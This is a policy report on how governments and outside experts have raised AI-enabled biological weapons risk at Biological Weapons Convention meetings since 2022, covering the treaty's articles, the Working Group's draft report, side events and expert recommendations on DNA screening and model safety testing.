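# Raising AI Risk at Biological Weapons Convention Meetings

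## The Biological Weapons Convention and the AI risk brought to it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans weapons made from germs or toxins, the poisons that living things produce. It dates from 1972 and came into force in 1975. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs web page *Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has only 15 articles. It binds 189 countries, known as states parties, and four more have signed but not ratified it. In recent years, their diplomats have met in Geneva several times a year.

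Since 2022, a number of biosecurity experts and some governments have used the treaty's meetings to raise a newer worry that artificial intelligence could make biological weapons easier to develop. They have tried official statements and papers, briefings for diplomats, a trial scientific review and a plan for a permanent advisory body. The United States has also offered to use AI to check whether countries obey the treaty. How far these efforts can go depends on the treaty's very broad coverage and the very limited institutional support behind it.

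### A ban that turns on purpose

Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins unless the kind and amount make sense for a peaceful purpose, such as medicine or protection against disease. The article also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile ends. It prohibits any biological agent or toxin held without a peaceful purpose rather than listing forbidden ones, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A government vaccine laboratory can therefore keep a deadly bacterium in its freezer, but doing so is a violation if the government means to spread it.

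The Convention's ban depends on what materials are for, and *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) connects a long-running disagreement to this. Russia has asked for agreed lists of pathogens and equipment, and for compliance checks that count materials. Most Western governments reject the idea because the quantity of a material proves little about its purpose.

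The ban already covers pathogens designed with the help of AI, without any amendment. The states parties settled the principle in 2011, well before the current wave of AI, at the seventh BWC Review Conference. Review Conferences bring together all states parties roughly every five years and can take binding political decisions. In 2011 the states parties declared that Article I covers natural agents and those "artificially created or altered", whatever their origin and method of production, and that it applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields of science.

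More recent work applies this explicitly to AI. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, places AI-designed pathogens within the treaty because coverage depends on purpose rather than technology. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* also concludes that the use of AI makes no difference to whether the treaty applies.

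*Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) dissents in part, arguing that technology is outpacing the treaty's definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". But it also counts the general purpose criterion as a strength, and much of its criticism is about targets. States parties have had harm to people, animals and plants in mind, and the paper calls for the treaty to cover harm to infrastructure and what it calls cyber-biothreats as well. That is a fair point about the edges of the definition, but it does not put an AI-designed disease outside the treaty's definition.

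Article I is harder to apply to AI software. An AI model is not a germ or a toxin, and it is a stretch to call a general chatbot equipment "designed" to use one. On an ordinary reading, a company that releases a model with dangerous biological knowledge does not breach Article I, and the treaty binds governments, not companies. If the treaty reaches AI developers at all, it does so through Article IV, which obliges each state party to take whatever measures it needs at home to prohibit and prevent what Article I forbids. The 2011 conference said these might include criminal law, laboratory security, training, codes of conduct, and efforts to make people in the private sector aware of the rules. A government could reasonably count safeguards on AI models as part of this duty. However, states carry out the duty "in accordance with their constitutional processes", and nobody in Geneva can force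 a government to include such safeguards.

Article X gives states parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of the reports that the independent observer Richard Guthrie writes from the meetings, describes it as one half of a bargain in which countries give up biological weapons and the controls that follow must not hold back their science. Delegations disagree about what the bargain requires. Some hold that economic sanctions and refusals of export licences violate Article X, while others answer that somebody has to control materials that can also serve a weapons programme. Any proposal to limit who gets access to a powerful biological AI tool would raise the same dispute.

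AI fits naturally under Article XII, which requires Review Conferences to take account of new scientific and technological developments. But *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (2023), a guide from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concluded that states parties had "never really undertaken a systematic in-depth review" of science at these conferences. Instead, they relied on a background paper compiled from voluntary government submissions. Five countries contributed in 2001 and ten in 2006, and delegates spent little time discussing the papers. Guthrie, using AI as his first example, adds that it is easier to notice that a field is moving fast than to work out what this means for the treaty.

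### What the treaty lacks

The treaty has no inspectors or other procedures for verifying that states parties obey it. A country that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia took allegations against the United States and Ukraine to the Council in 2022, and the Council rejected them.

Otherwise the system relies on what governments volunteer. Each year they are supposed to submit reports, called confidence-building measures, on relevant laboratories, outbreaks and programmes. In 2011 the Review Conference noted an "urgent need" for more of them to take part. Reporting on compliance is even less complete. The Implementation Support Unit, the small UN-based staff that services the treaty, gathered national accounts of compliance for the 2016 conference. UNIDIR counted contributions from 29 of 177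 states parties.

The convention also has no scientific board or other standing group of experts to advise members on what new technologies imply. The Implementation Support Unit cannot fill this gap. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists only ten people in the secretariat of that three-week meeting, four of them interns. The conference gave the unit one extra full-time post, but only until 2027. The unit's own mandate expires unless each Review Conference renews it.

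The convention is also short of money. UN rules require the funds for a meeting to be in hand before it can take place, so countries that pay late put scheduled meetings at risk. The same document urges them to pay on time. Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand, told delegates in August 2025 that the treaty lacked "an independent verification mechanism, sustainable funding and dedicated technical capacity".

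The states parties once came fairly close to fixing the largest of these gaps. Through the later 1990s they negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, to create a verification system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks ended. According to *The BWC Working Group* (2023), an earlier report in Guthrie's series for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), Washington said it could not agree to anything that might come out of the talks. The Review Conference later that year also broke down, and the states parties suspended it for almost a year. In 2002 they settled for annual meetings of experts and of states parties, which produced much discussion but hardly any agreed conclusions. Verification was more or less off the agenda for two decades. As Littlewood and Lentzos point out, China, Iran and Russia still blame the treaty's weaknesses mainly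 on the American decision.

The treaty sets a strong shared rule, which is worth something even with nobody to police it. Biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared fifty years ago, and Guthrie credits the treaty with a major part in that. The claim is hard to test, since militaries may also have found such weapons unattractive for their own reasons.

### The 2022 mandate

The ninth Review Conference met from 28 November to 16 December 2022, with 137 delegations. Its committee went through the treaty article by article over 11 meetings but could not agree on a text, and a draft declaration on the articles failed on the last day. The conference agreed only on a set of decisions about future work. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), called the method "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral", meaning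 that delegates struck out whatever somebody objected to and put off the important choices.

They put them off to a new Working Group, open to all states parties, whose task is to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Its mandate has seven topics:

- cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
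- national implementation
- help and preparedness in case of an attack, under Article VII
- organisation, institutions and finance

The group got 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, or 60 in all. It must adopt its report by consensus, so any state party can block it. The report goes to the tenth Review Conference, due by the end of 2027, or to an earlier special conference. The group can only make recommendations. Still, including "compliance" and "verification" in its mandate was a real change, because some governments had long resisted any discussion of them.

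None of the 2022 decisions mentions artificial intelligence. It fits most obviously under the second topic, but delegations could equally raise it under national implementation or verification, and some have.

Two further paragraphs go beyond topics for discussion. Paragraph 18 concerns a mechanism to support cooperation under Article X (the cooperation mechanism), and paragraph 19 concerns a mechanism to review scientific and technological developments and advise states parties on them (the science advisory mechanism). In both, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" the mechanism and leaves it to the Working Group to recommend how. The conference thus agreed that its members would try to design a science board, but did not create one. Earlier drafts of paragraph 19 contained more, but negotiators removed many details in the final week as they looked for wording that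 everyone could accept.

The two mechanisms were paired for political reasons. Many countries care more about cooperation than about science advice, and by Guthrie's account the promise on Article X was key to getting consensus on the whole package. Since then, the two mechanisms have advanced or stalled together. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that when the Working Group convened in August 2026, it had ten working days left and neither mechanism existed.

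### Who can speak

Governments can participate fully in the meetings. They make statements in the general debate, negotiate, and submit working papers, which enter the official record. In 2023, they submitted 46 working papers to the Working Group. The rules for Review Conferences permit a vote on matters of substance as a last resort, after a 48-hour pause. UNIDIR found that the states parties had never held such a vote, and the people it interviewed generally advised against holding one.

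Non-governmental organisations speak at Review Conferences by custom. *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, an older version of the rules available from the Federation of American Scientists, entitles UN officials to submit material orally and in writing. It allows non-governmental organisations to attend the plenary and ask for the documents, but does not give them a right to speak. Review Conferences after 1996 have set aside an informal session for their statements. These organisations also hold side events, which are breakfast and lunchtime briefings that run alongside the official meeting but have no formal standing in it. Three non-governmental organisations sent six people to the first Review Conference in 1980, and 48 non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended in 2022.

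Outside experts can also contribute to the formal proceedings. A government can put an expert on its delegation, which UNIDIR encourages, or submit a working paper that draws on an expert's analysis. The Working Group has held panel discussions with experts, 13 of them in its first year.

The custom of holding a session for non-governmental organisations proved fragile in December 2023 at the Meeting of States Parties, the short annual gathering of the treaty's members. Russia would not accept a programme of work that included the session because, it said, the rules did not provide for it. BWPP's *The opening day of the BWC MSP* (2023) reports that nearly 40 delegations spoke and all disagreed with Russia. The plenary still broke off for consultations, and procedure took up most of a day that delegates had hoped to spend on general debate.

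### How much AI adds to the danger

Concerns about AI-enabled biology involve two sorts of system. The first is the general chatbot, built on a large language model. The Future of Life Institute's *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper from a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that chatbots give many more people access to hazardous knowledge and reduce the skill needed for misuse. The second is the specialised biological model, which predicts how molecules behave or proposes new ones. It is most useful to people who already have training and a laboratory, and the concern is that it could help them make something more harmful than anything found in nature. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), an online briefing held with the Implementation Support Unit, covered these specialised models.

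Chatbots and design models raise issues under different parts of the treaty. If chatbots are the main danger, the likely culprit is an individual or a small group, and the remedy lies in Article IV and national law. If design models are the main danger, well-equipped state programmes also become a concern, which makes Article I and the unsolved problem of verification relevant.

The best direct test of chatbots so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This result deserves more weight than any written exam because the trial measured practical work, where beginners would be expected to get stuck. However, a trial of 153 people could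 miss a modest effect, this one covered only novices, and it used models from mid-2025, while today's models are much more capable.

The developers' own judgements point to more risk, at least for the newer models. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has two thresholds for chemical and biological danger, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A company's assessment of its own product is not ideal evidence, but the company has little commercial reason to overstate the danger, so the finding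 on the lower threshold is worth taking seriously. That finding does not contradict the trial, which tested older models on beginners.

The evidence on design models is of a different kind. Opening the August 2026 session, the Working Group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said this was creating "new security challenges" along with opportunities for medicine, and that capabilities might advance faster than the collective ability to govern them. The reports show that AI can now design new viruses that work, which was a speculative idea not long ago. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because a new virus can be harmless to people and someone who wants to do harm may not need a new one. The University of Cambridge paper raises a similar doubt about one of the first studies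 to cause alarm, in which an AI tool proposed possible chemical weapons, because many toxins are already known and the tool did not consider whether the chemicals it proposed would be stable.

The danger from chatbots was hard to detect among beginners in 2025 and has probably grown since. The danger from design models is plausible but largely unmeasured. Specialists could debate either claim at length, but the treaty gives nobody the job of doing so on its members' behalf. A delegate who hears about an AI-designed virus therefore has to ask experts back home, if the country has any, or go to a lunchtime briefing.

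## What governments have said about AI in the meetings since 2022

Governments have raised AI in the Working Group since its first substantive session in August 2023, mostly as an example of fast-moving science. They have been much slower to include it in a text that the states parties might adopt.

### How a subject gets onto the record

Anyone can watch on UN Web TV what delegations say about AI in the plenary, the formal sitting open to all states parties. However, the report the Working Group adopted at the close of its December 2025 session recorded little more than the fact of the session and a list of the documents submitted, including four working papers, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). A government that submits its view of AI as a working paper therefore gets a numbered document and a line in the report. If it only speaks,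 it leaves a video and a machine-made transcript, which the United Nations labels as not being an official record.

Neither route commits governments to anything. A commitment would require the wording to be included in the Working Group's final report and a Review Conference to act on it. The final report is based on a draft kept by Meyer, the chair. He circulated a paper of possible elements in May 2025, took comments, and at the end of July produced a "rolling text", which he described as a tool rather than an outcome. By 1 October he had expanded it into a full draft report.

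The draft was colour-coded after the December 2025 session. According to CBW Events, green marks text that delegations have agreed in a formal sitting, and yellow marks text they have agreed only in informal talks. Uncoloured text is still open, and square brackets mark proposals that have not won agreement. Even green text is provisional, because no delegation is bound by its agreement to a paragraph if the report as a whole is not agreed. For a sentence about AI to be included in the report, a government would have to propose it, the chair would have to put it in the draft, and no delegation could object to it up to the last day.

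### August 2023

The states parties held a series of expert meetings between the Review Conferences of 2016 and 2022. One strand of these meetings dealt only with science, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Review of scientific and technological developments* (2023). Much of the material was about biotechnology itself. For the August 2018 meeting, for example, the United States submitted *Recent Advances in Gene Editing and Synthesis Technologies and their Implications* (2018), a paper on "dual use" techniques, which can serve medicine or a weapons programme. The 2022 conference included nothing about AI in its decisions.

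The Working Group spent three days of its August 2023 session discussing science, and delegates repeatedly pointed to advances outside the life sciences that change what biology can do for good or ill. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023) reports that they cited AI more often than any other such advance. They said AI tools could find new and cheaper routes to medicines and detect the early signs of an outbreak in disease data, but that similar tools could also find new and cheaper ways to make a germ more infectious or harder to treat.

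Delegates described a risk from design tools. The account does not mention chatbots, which is not very surprising because ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time. Delegates did say that more people were becoming able to do biology, but they attributed this to falling costs. They said that once-expensive procedures now cost a fraction of their old price and that some people can carry out experiments on their own.

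The UN disarmament office's page for the session, UNODA (2023), also lists 27 working papers from governments. Judging by their titles, eight deal with science or scientific advice. AI appears in none of the titles, and synthetic biology (the redesign of living things for new purposes) appears in the title of one paper, from Russia.

Delegates referred most often to three of the science papers, which came from governments that wanted different things. The American paper (WP.4) gives background on scientific advances for a discussion of how to strengthen the treaty, and the British one (WP.8) gives examples of developments that a new, structured review process could take up. Both governments wanted the treaty to keep up with new science. Iran's paper (WP.12) is about advances in biology and the "urgent need to maximize their availability to developing countries".

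None of this produced a measure on AI. Apart from the proposed science advisory mechanism, delegates discussed codes of conduct for scientists more than any other measure, and many mentioned the Tianjin guidelines, a set of voluntary principles named after a Chinese city. There was time to discuss AI further, because delegations had asked for less speaking time than the schedule allowed. This left long pauses in the plenary, and the organisers filled some of them with informal talks.

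The number of papers on science fell sharply after 2023. CBW Events counts one relevant paper at the August 2024 session, from the United Kingdom, and one in December 2024, from the European Union. There was also only one in August 2025, from Russia, on the principles of the proposed science advisory mechanism. By then much of the effort had moved into informal talks on how to design that mechanism, so the drop does not prove that governments had lost interest. Still, they added very little about science to the official record in two years when AI was improving fast.

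The August 2025 session also ran out of speakers. The timetable gave science two days, but by lunchtime on the second nobody else wanted to speak, so Meyer moved on to the next subject. Some delegates had left to help colleagues at the plastics treaty negotiations, held at the same time. Twice in two years, governments had time to discuss science and did not use it. The lack of progress on AI is therefore more likely to be because many delegations are very small and have nobody who could say something specific than because agendas are crowded.

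### Whether to name technologies

The rolling text before delegates in August 2025 included a section on science, mostly about codes of conduct, guidelines, regulation and ways of looking ahead. Some paragraphs named particular technologies. Several delegates thought this unwise and asked for "technology-agnostic" text.

They reasoned that the text would become part of a decision of a Review Conference or a special conference, that science would move on, and that new areas of concern would emerge that nobody had listed. Guthrie adds in their favour that many analysts think the treaty has covered all of the life sciences for fifty years because its definitions do not single out any technology. His account does not name these delegates or record anyone defending the specific references.

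The comparison with the treaty is imperfect. Broad wording strengthens Article I because it is a ban, but the science section of the draft is closer to a list of tasks for governments, and those need to be specific. A health ministry could keep a promise to watch "emerging technologies" without changing what it does, whereas a promise to look at biological AI models would require someone there to find out what those are.

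The text could have named AI without being tied to 2025. Drafters can introduce an example with "such as", and a later Review Conference can remove it if it becomes outdated. The reference might look slightly dated by the Review Conference after next, due in 2032, but that would do less harm than seven years without any mention of AI.

There are better arguments for leaving AI out. Once a text names some technologies, a government looking for an excuse can argue that the others do not count. Each named item also gives some delegation a reason to object, which makes consensus harder to reach.

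The dispute over the Tianjin guidelines suggests that the second worry is realistic. In the October 2025 draft, states parties "welcome" the guidelines as one useful model. When the Working Group returned to the sentence in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting it. Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines. China, recalling that an earlier text had said "endorse", would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The guidelines are only a voluntary code for scientists. A sentence on AI, where the United States and China are also commercial rivals, would probably have been at least as hard to agree on.

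The delegates who wanted general wording may well have been right about what could be agreed, but too relaxed about the mostly practical drawbacks of leaving AI out. Without AI in the text, an official who wants to raise the issue of biological AI models at home has no agreed sentence to cite, and a delegation that wants to know what other countries are doing about these models has no agreed basis for asking.

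### Security and development

Delegations' comments on the rolling text's science proposals mostly followed from their existing views of the treaty. Those most concerned with security wanted scientific reviews to give warning of new threats, while those most concerned with development stressed the potential benefits of international cooperation. Guthrie thought it significant that neither side criticised the other, and there were explicit statements that encouraging responsible innovation would support the right to peaceful uses under Article X.

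The two outlooks lead governments to ask different questions about the same AI tool. If it can find a cheap way to make a new medicine and also a cheap way to make a germ resist treatment, a government concerned with security will ask who should be kept away from it, while one concerned with development will ask whether its own scientists will get it. Governments can't answer either of these fair questions with a text that says only that AI brings risks and benefits.

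In August 2025, South Africa made a joint statement for the African Group, and China made one for itself, Brazil and Pakistan. Uganda's statement for the non-aligned countries, a large bloc of mainly developing states, had a section on science. Two years earlier, the non-aligned countries had submitted a paper on measures concerning science, and China had submitted its own on promoting cooperation on peaceful uses. Guthrie lists the 2025 statements as contributions on science in general and does not report a separate position on AI for any of the three groups, so they are not evidence of a Chinese or African policy on AI-enabled biology. The emphasis on cooperation is clear enough, and any proposal on AI would have to contend with it.

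The two camps also overlap. India belongs to the non-aligned group, yet in August 2025 it joined the United States in submitting a paper on national implementation. When introducing the paper, India (2025) warned that advances in science and technology "lower the barriers for misuse" and that terrorists may have more access to biological knowledge and tools than ever before. This warning resembles the usual worry about chatbots, and India raised it under national implementation, the topic that would cover national rules for AI companies.

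The United States has talked about the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Its side event in December 2025, advertised in the UNODA flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), presented AI as a way to verify and enforce the treaty. The benefits that delegates had mentioned in 2023, cheaper medicines and earlier outbreak warnings, appeal to a different audience.

### Iran's argument about chemistry

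Most of these disagreements are about emphasis. Iran reportedly raised a more basic one at the December 2025 session, arguing that biology with a significant chemical aspect falls outside the treaty. The reply was that this reading would open a loophole.

The reply looks right. Toxins are chemicals, and Article I covers them however they are made. Much of modern biology also involves chemistry. Laboratories can make DNA chemically, which is one way to turn an AI-designed virus into a real one. If the treaty excluded such work because it involves chemistry, it would leave out some of the activities that have made people worry about AI.

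Toxins also come under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It is reasonable to ask whether both treaties need to cover them. Delegates noted the overlap in August 2023, and many of them dislike paying two bodies to do the same job. Two treaties can ban the same poison without harm, but a gap between them would be dangerous. Excluding a virus assembled from chemically made DNA from the Biological Weapons Convention would create such a gap, because the virus is not a poison in the ordinary sense and would fit poorly under the chemical treaty.

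The argument also affects the value of the draft's general wording. Delegates who prefer not to name AI rely on broad terms such as "converging technologies" to cover it, but these terms include AI only as long as governments agree to read them broadly.

### What is left in the draft

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which Meyer issued on 1 October, does not mention AI in its recommendations on any of the seven topics. The terms of reference for the proposed science advisory mechanism do not mention it either. Some paragraphs of the July text had named technologies, but the science section of the October draft names none, so the delegates who wanted general wording seem to have prevailed within two months.

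AI would have to fall under the phrase "emerging and converging technologies", which occurs in two paragraphs of the science section. In paragraph 10, governments "are encouraged to maintain continuous vigilance" over such technologies and are invited to share their national approaches in working papers and presentations. Under paragraph 13, governments should take account of their national circumstances and relevant international instruments when developing national measures to prohibit and prevent the deliberate misuse of biology arising from these technologies.

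Paragraph 13 is the more useful of the two because it fits the existing duty under Article IV, and a government could cite it to support regulating biological AI models. A government could still cite "national circumstances" as a reason to do nothing.

The rest of the section commits governments to even less. They may voluntarily use horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new technologies, and share their views on opportunities and risks. Only the Implementation Support Unit is given a definite task. It is to help collect the views of scientific and technical experts from a broad range of disciplines, which could include AI. It would have to do so "within existing mandates and available resources", and its resources amount to four full-time posts.

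At least one outside expert has proposed wording to fill the gap. Paragraph 8 of the draft encourages voluntary codes of conduct for "relevant national professionals". In recommendations from panellists that UNIDIR (2026) published in January, one panellist objected that the Tianjin guidelines are aimed largely at laboratory scientists, while computer scientists and AI engineers without any biosecurity training are now a major source of risk. The panellist proposed adding "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology" to the paragraph, so that the norms would also reach people working outside laboratories.

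This is a modest request and a good one. It would not date quickly, because it names a group of people rather than a technique, and it would not restrict anyone's access. It would direct governments to talk to a profession that most of them have probably never connected with biological weapons. However, the codes would still be voluntary, so an AI company with no interest in biosecurity could ignore them. A panellist also cannot amend the draft, so a government would have to adopt the wording as its own.

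Meyer has named AI himself. In his opening remarks to the August 2026 session, he warned that governance might fall behind AI-enabled biology and told delegates, "Closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters." He also spoke of "the convergence of AI and biology", which is probably the best explanation of "converging technologies" that delegates will get. His remarks have no force, because the states parties would be adopting only the draft, but a later government could quote them to show what people had in mind at the time.

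In the same remarks he urged delegations that disliked any part of the draft to propose "clear and concrete alternative wording". The first yellow paragraph he tried to turn green met an objection, and so did a number of others. On science, the arguments CBW Events recorded that week were about the balance of regions and sexes among the experts, undeclared conflicts of interest, and how often the new body should report. Guthrie's reports do not mention any delegation proposing wording on AI, although the chair had just given AI as the reason for their work.

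The Implementation Support Unit sent out the latest version of the draft on 27 August. The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any government that wants the final report to mention AI will have to find wording that every other delegation will accept in those five days.

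## How outside experts put AI in front of delegates

Outside experts cannot propose wording for the Working Group's report or block anyone else's. A researcher who wants the report to mention AI has to persuade a delegate, who usually has to persuade a ministry at home. Researchers and campaigners try to persuade delegates at side events, in writing and in private. Some also work directly with delegations.

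### Breakfast and lunchtime events

Side events are the easiest way for outside experts to raise AI with delegates. They last 45 minutes before the morning plenary or 90 minutes over lunch, and governments, UN bodies, research institutes and campaign groups all organise them. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed 20 for the two-week session of December 2024, and two of the descriptions mentioned AI. One of those events was mainly about responding quickly to outbreaks, and the other presented the science academies' trial review of AI. For the one-week session of August 2026, UNODA listed 12, and three of the descriptions mentioned AI, including one for an American and German event on using AI to implement the treaty.

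NTI (2025) announced two side events for the August 2025 session. It scheduled the one on AI for lunchtime on 13 August, the first of the two days set aside for science. The panel was to discuss a statement from the AIxBio Global Forum, NTI's platform for experts, policymakers and companies ("AIxBio" means the overlap of AI and biology). The statement calls on governments, industry, scientists and funders to protect against misuse. The other event launched a report on making bioscience research more transparent, which has more to do with states' suspicions of each other than with AI.

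*A Call to Action*, NTI's invitation to the AI event, called for technical and policy solutions, international best practices and government incentives to adopt them. Delegates could not supply any of these from Geneva, and at most could send the statement home and perhaps mention it in the plenary. The plenary had run out of speakers on science by lunchtime the next day, and CBW Events' account of the debate mentions neither the statement nor any proposal on AI. Delegates tend to speak from instructions written in advance, so a lunchtime panel was more likely to influence a later session. But Meyer's draft report, issued seven weeks later, did not mention AI either.

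The August 2026 session had speakers with more direct knowledge. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, arranged for Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic, Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to explain what current systems can and cannot do, how fast this is changing and what the evidence does not yet support. According to the announcement, advanced AI is beginning to lower "tacit-knowledge" barriers, meaning it can partly replace the practical know-how people normally acquire in a laboratory.

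That claim goes further than the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Company staff may well have better evidence on newer models, but they choose how much of it to disclose. The event appealed to delegates because they could put the same question to American and Chinese developers in one room. But the organisers had only 45 minutes for four speakers and a discussion, and they asked delegates only to discuss how governments and the treaty might respond.

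UNODA and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, instead ran a simulation, "Outbreak Unknown", on the opening day of the same session. Participants worked in teams to manage a fast-moving health emergency. They had to deal with uncertainty, competing priorities and the difficulty of coordinating between countries, while learning how AI and biotechnology are converging. A discussion afterwards linked the exercise to the current debates in the Working Group. The simulation required no technical background and was part of a series funded by the European Union.

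A simulation suits this audience because a diplomat who has had to decide what to do about a suspicious outbreak will probably remember the problem better than one who has watched slides. But places were limited, and the exercise took only 90 minutes. RAND, an American research organisation, planned to present the results of a similar exercise that Friday. Its scenario was about how states might judge a biological event of unclear origin when new technology adds to the uncertainty. RAND intended the findings to inform the talks on science advice and on help for countries under attack.

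UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two events on 20 and 21 August. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the first was about how to design the science advisory mechanism. Speakers from existing advisory bodies advised recording disagreements between experts openly in a final report. They also warned that scientific advice has an effect only after somebody explains it in terms diplomats understand, and recommended short briefs and informal meetings to do this.

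The other event was about tools that governments could use without waiting for a verification system. RAND presented an index that grades the risk of AI-enabled biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, in order to identify the dangerous ones early without restricting all the others. Two Hamburg universities are testing an AI model that learns the normal pattern of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and raises an alert if it changes, which could mean that somebody has substituted a harmful strain. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation based in Switzerland, showed an open-source system that helps companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

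The main obstacle in Geneva is getting states parties to agree, but a government can use RAND's index or require DNA screening under its own laws without the others' agreement. An expert can therefore make progress by persuading a single health ministry to do either, even if this never appears in the Working Group's report.

### Proposals on paper

Most side events give delegates information and leave them to decide what to do with it. *Panelists' Recommendations*, which UNIDIR posted in December 2025 and again in January, is more useful to a delegate because it contains three experts' requests, some of which are tied to particular paragraphs of the draft report.

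Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, wanted states parties to establish the science advisory mechanism and make AI and the life sciences its first "broad theme". Nelson argued that the new body should not spend its first year choosing a subject, because AI models change within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. Naming the theme in advance would add little burden, since the body would need a first subject anyway. But it would also give any government uneasy about AI a new reason to object to the body itself, and AI is such an obvious subject that the experts might well choose it on their own.

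Nelson also proposed a digital verification exercise in which states parties would simulate a violation and see whether AI could detect it from public information and trade data. The draft encourages trials of ways to check compliance, which in the past have meant mock inspections. The exercise would be cheaper than an inspection, and a failure would be informative. Some delegations would probably resist, because several speakers raised concerns in August 2025 about any use of open sources in verification.

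Nelson also proposed that the "equipment" countries share for peaceful biology under Article X should include cloud computing and credits for using AI models remotely. The developer would keep the model on its own servers, so a laboratory in a poorer country could use it without receiving a copy. This is a clever way to interest governments that care more about cooperation than security, but the supplier could cut off access at any moment, and countries that already resent being refused export licences may not want to depend on it.

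Geoffrey Otim, another panellist, asked for a shared safety framework for AI design tools in biology. It would cover safety filters, risk-based access levels, definitions of forbidden areas, developers' responsibilities and audit expectations. Otim also wanted it to ensure that countries in the global South could use the beneficial tools. The proposal addresses the software more directly than anything in the draft, but the treaty has four full-time staff and nobody to write such a framework or keep it up to date.

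Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asked for much less. Zakaria wanted the advisory mechanism to share its findings on AI design tools promptly so that countries could, if they wished, use them to find gaps in their own laws and ask for help. The proposal used the draft's own language, including "upon their request", so a delegation could insert it almost unchanged. Few governments would have grounds to object, but the proposal would not require any government to act on the findings.

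A group that meets mostly outside the treaty meetings produced a longer list. INHR, a non-profit with a Geneva branch, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, run a dialogue on military AI between Americans, Chinese and others. Participants include retired generals, diplomats and company staff from 13 countries, among them Russia. In 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology. In 2025 the working group met other experts at a UN-linked AI summit and the treaty meetings in Geneva, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and online. Members took part as individuals and did not represent their governments.

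INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* contains 20 proposals. The group wants governments to make safety testing of the most capable models routine and to have experts try to get dangerous biological help from them. If checking the models' answers in a laboratory could create something dangerous, testers should use safe substitute experiments instead. The group also asks governments to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, name a national contact point for AI and biology, and consider when to limit open access to certain biological models.

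Only one of the 20 proposals is about the Biological Weapons Convention. Under it, governments would bolster the treaty by "considering the creation of a process or mechanism" to advise states parties on AI and other emerging technologies. This is weaker than what the states parties had already agreed in 2022. The group seems right to focus on national rules, since governments can regulate AI companies and the Working Group cannot. Fifteen organisations endorsed the list, including a Tianjin University centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Agreement between Chinese and American institutions on testing and DNA screening is worth having, even if it needed cautious wording. But it shows only that experts can agree, and according to the list, not every participant shares the views in it.

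During the August 2025 session, CBW Events reports, the Russian delegation pointed out that non-governmental observers had produced more papers for the meeting than the states parties had. Russia was discussing observers' access and seems to have meant that they already had plenty of opportunity to contribute. Other delegations replied that experts would be more useful if they could also join the discussion. The gap in the number of papers reflects how little governments were writing as much as how active the observers were. A paper from an outside group also has less standing than a government's working paper, so a delegation can ignore it without explaining why.

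### Working through delegations

An expert can get closer to the negotiations by working with a government. The Johns Hopkins center did this in August 2026, when it organised an event with Panama and Peru on mirror biology, the study of molecules and possibly organisms that are mirror images of those in nature. The event was to consider tracking mirror biology through a future science review and through confidence-building measures. The diplomats who spoke for the two countries had helped to shape the relevant parts of the draft. Grisselle Rodríguez had coordinated Working Group talks on science, and Angel Horna had coordinated talks on confidence-building measures. The Simon Institute's briefing on AI had no government as co-organiser.

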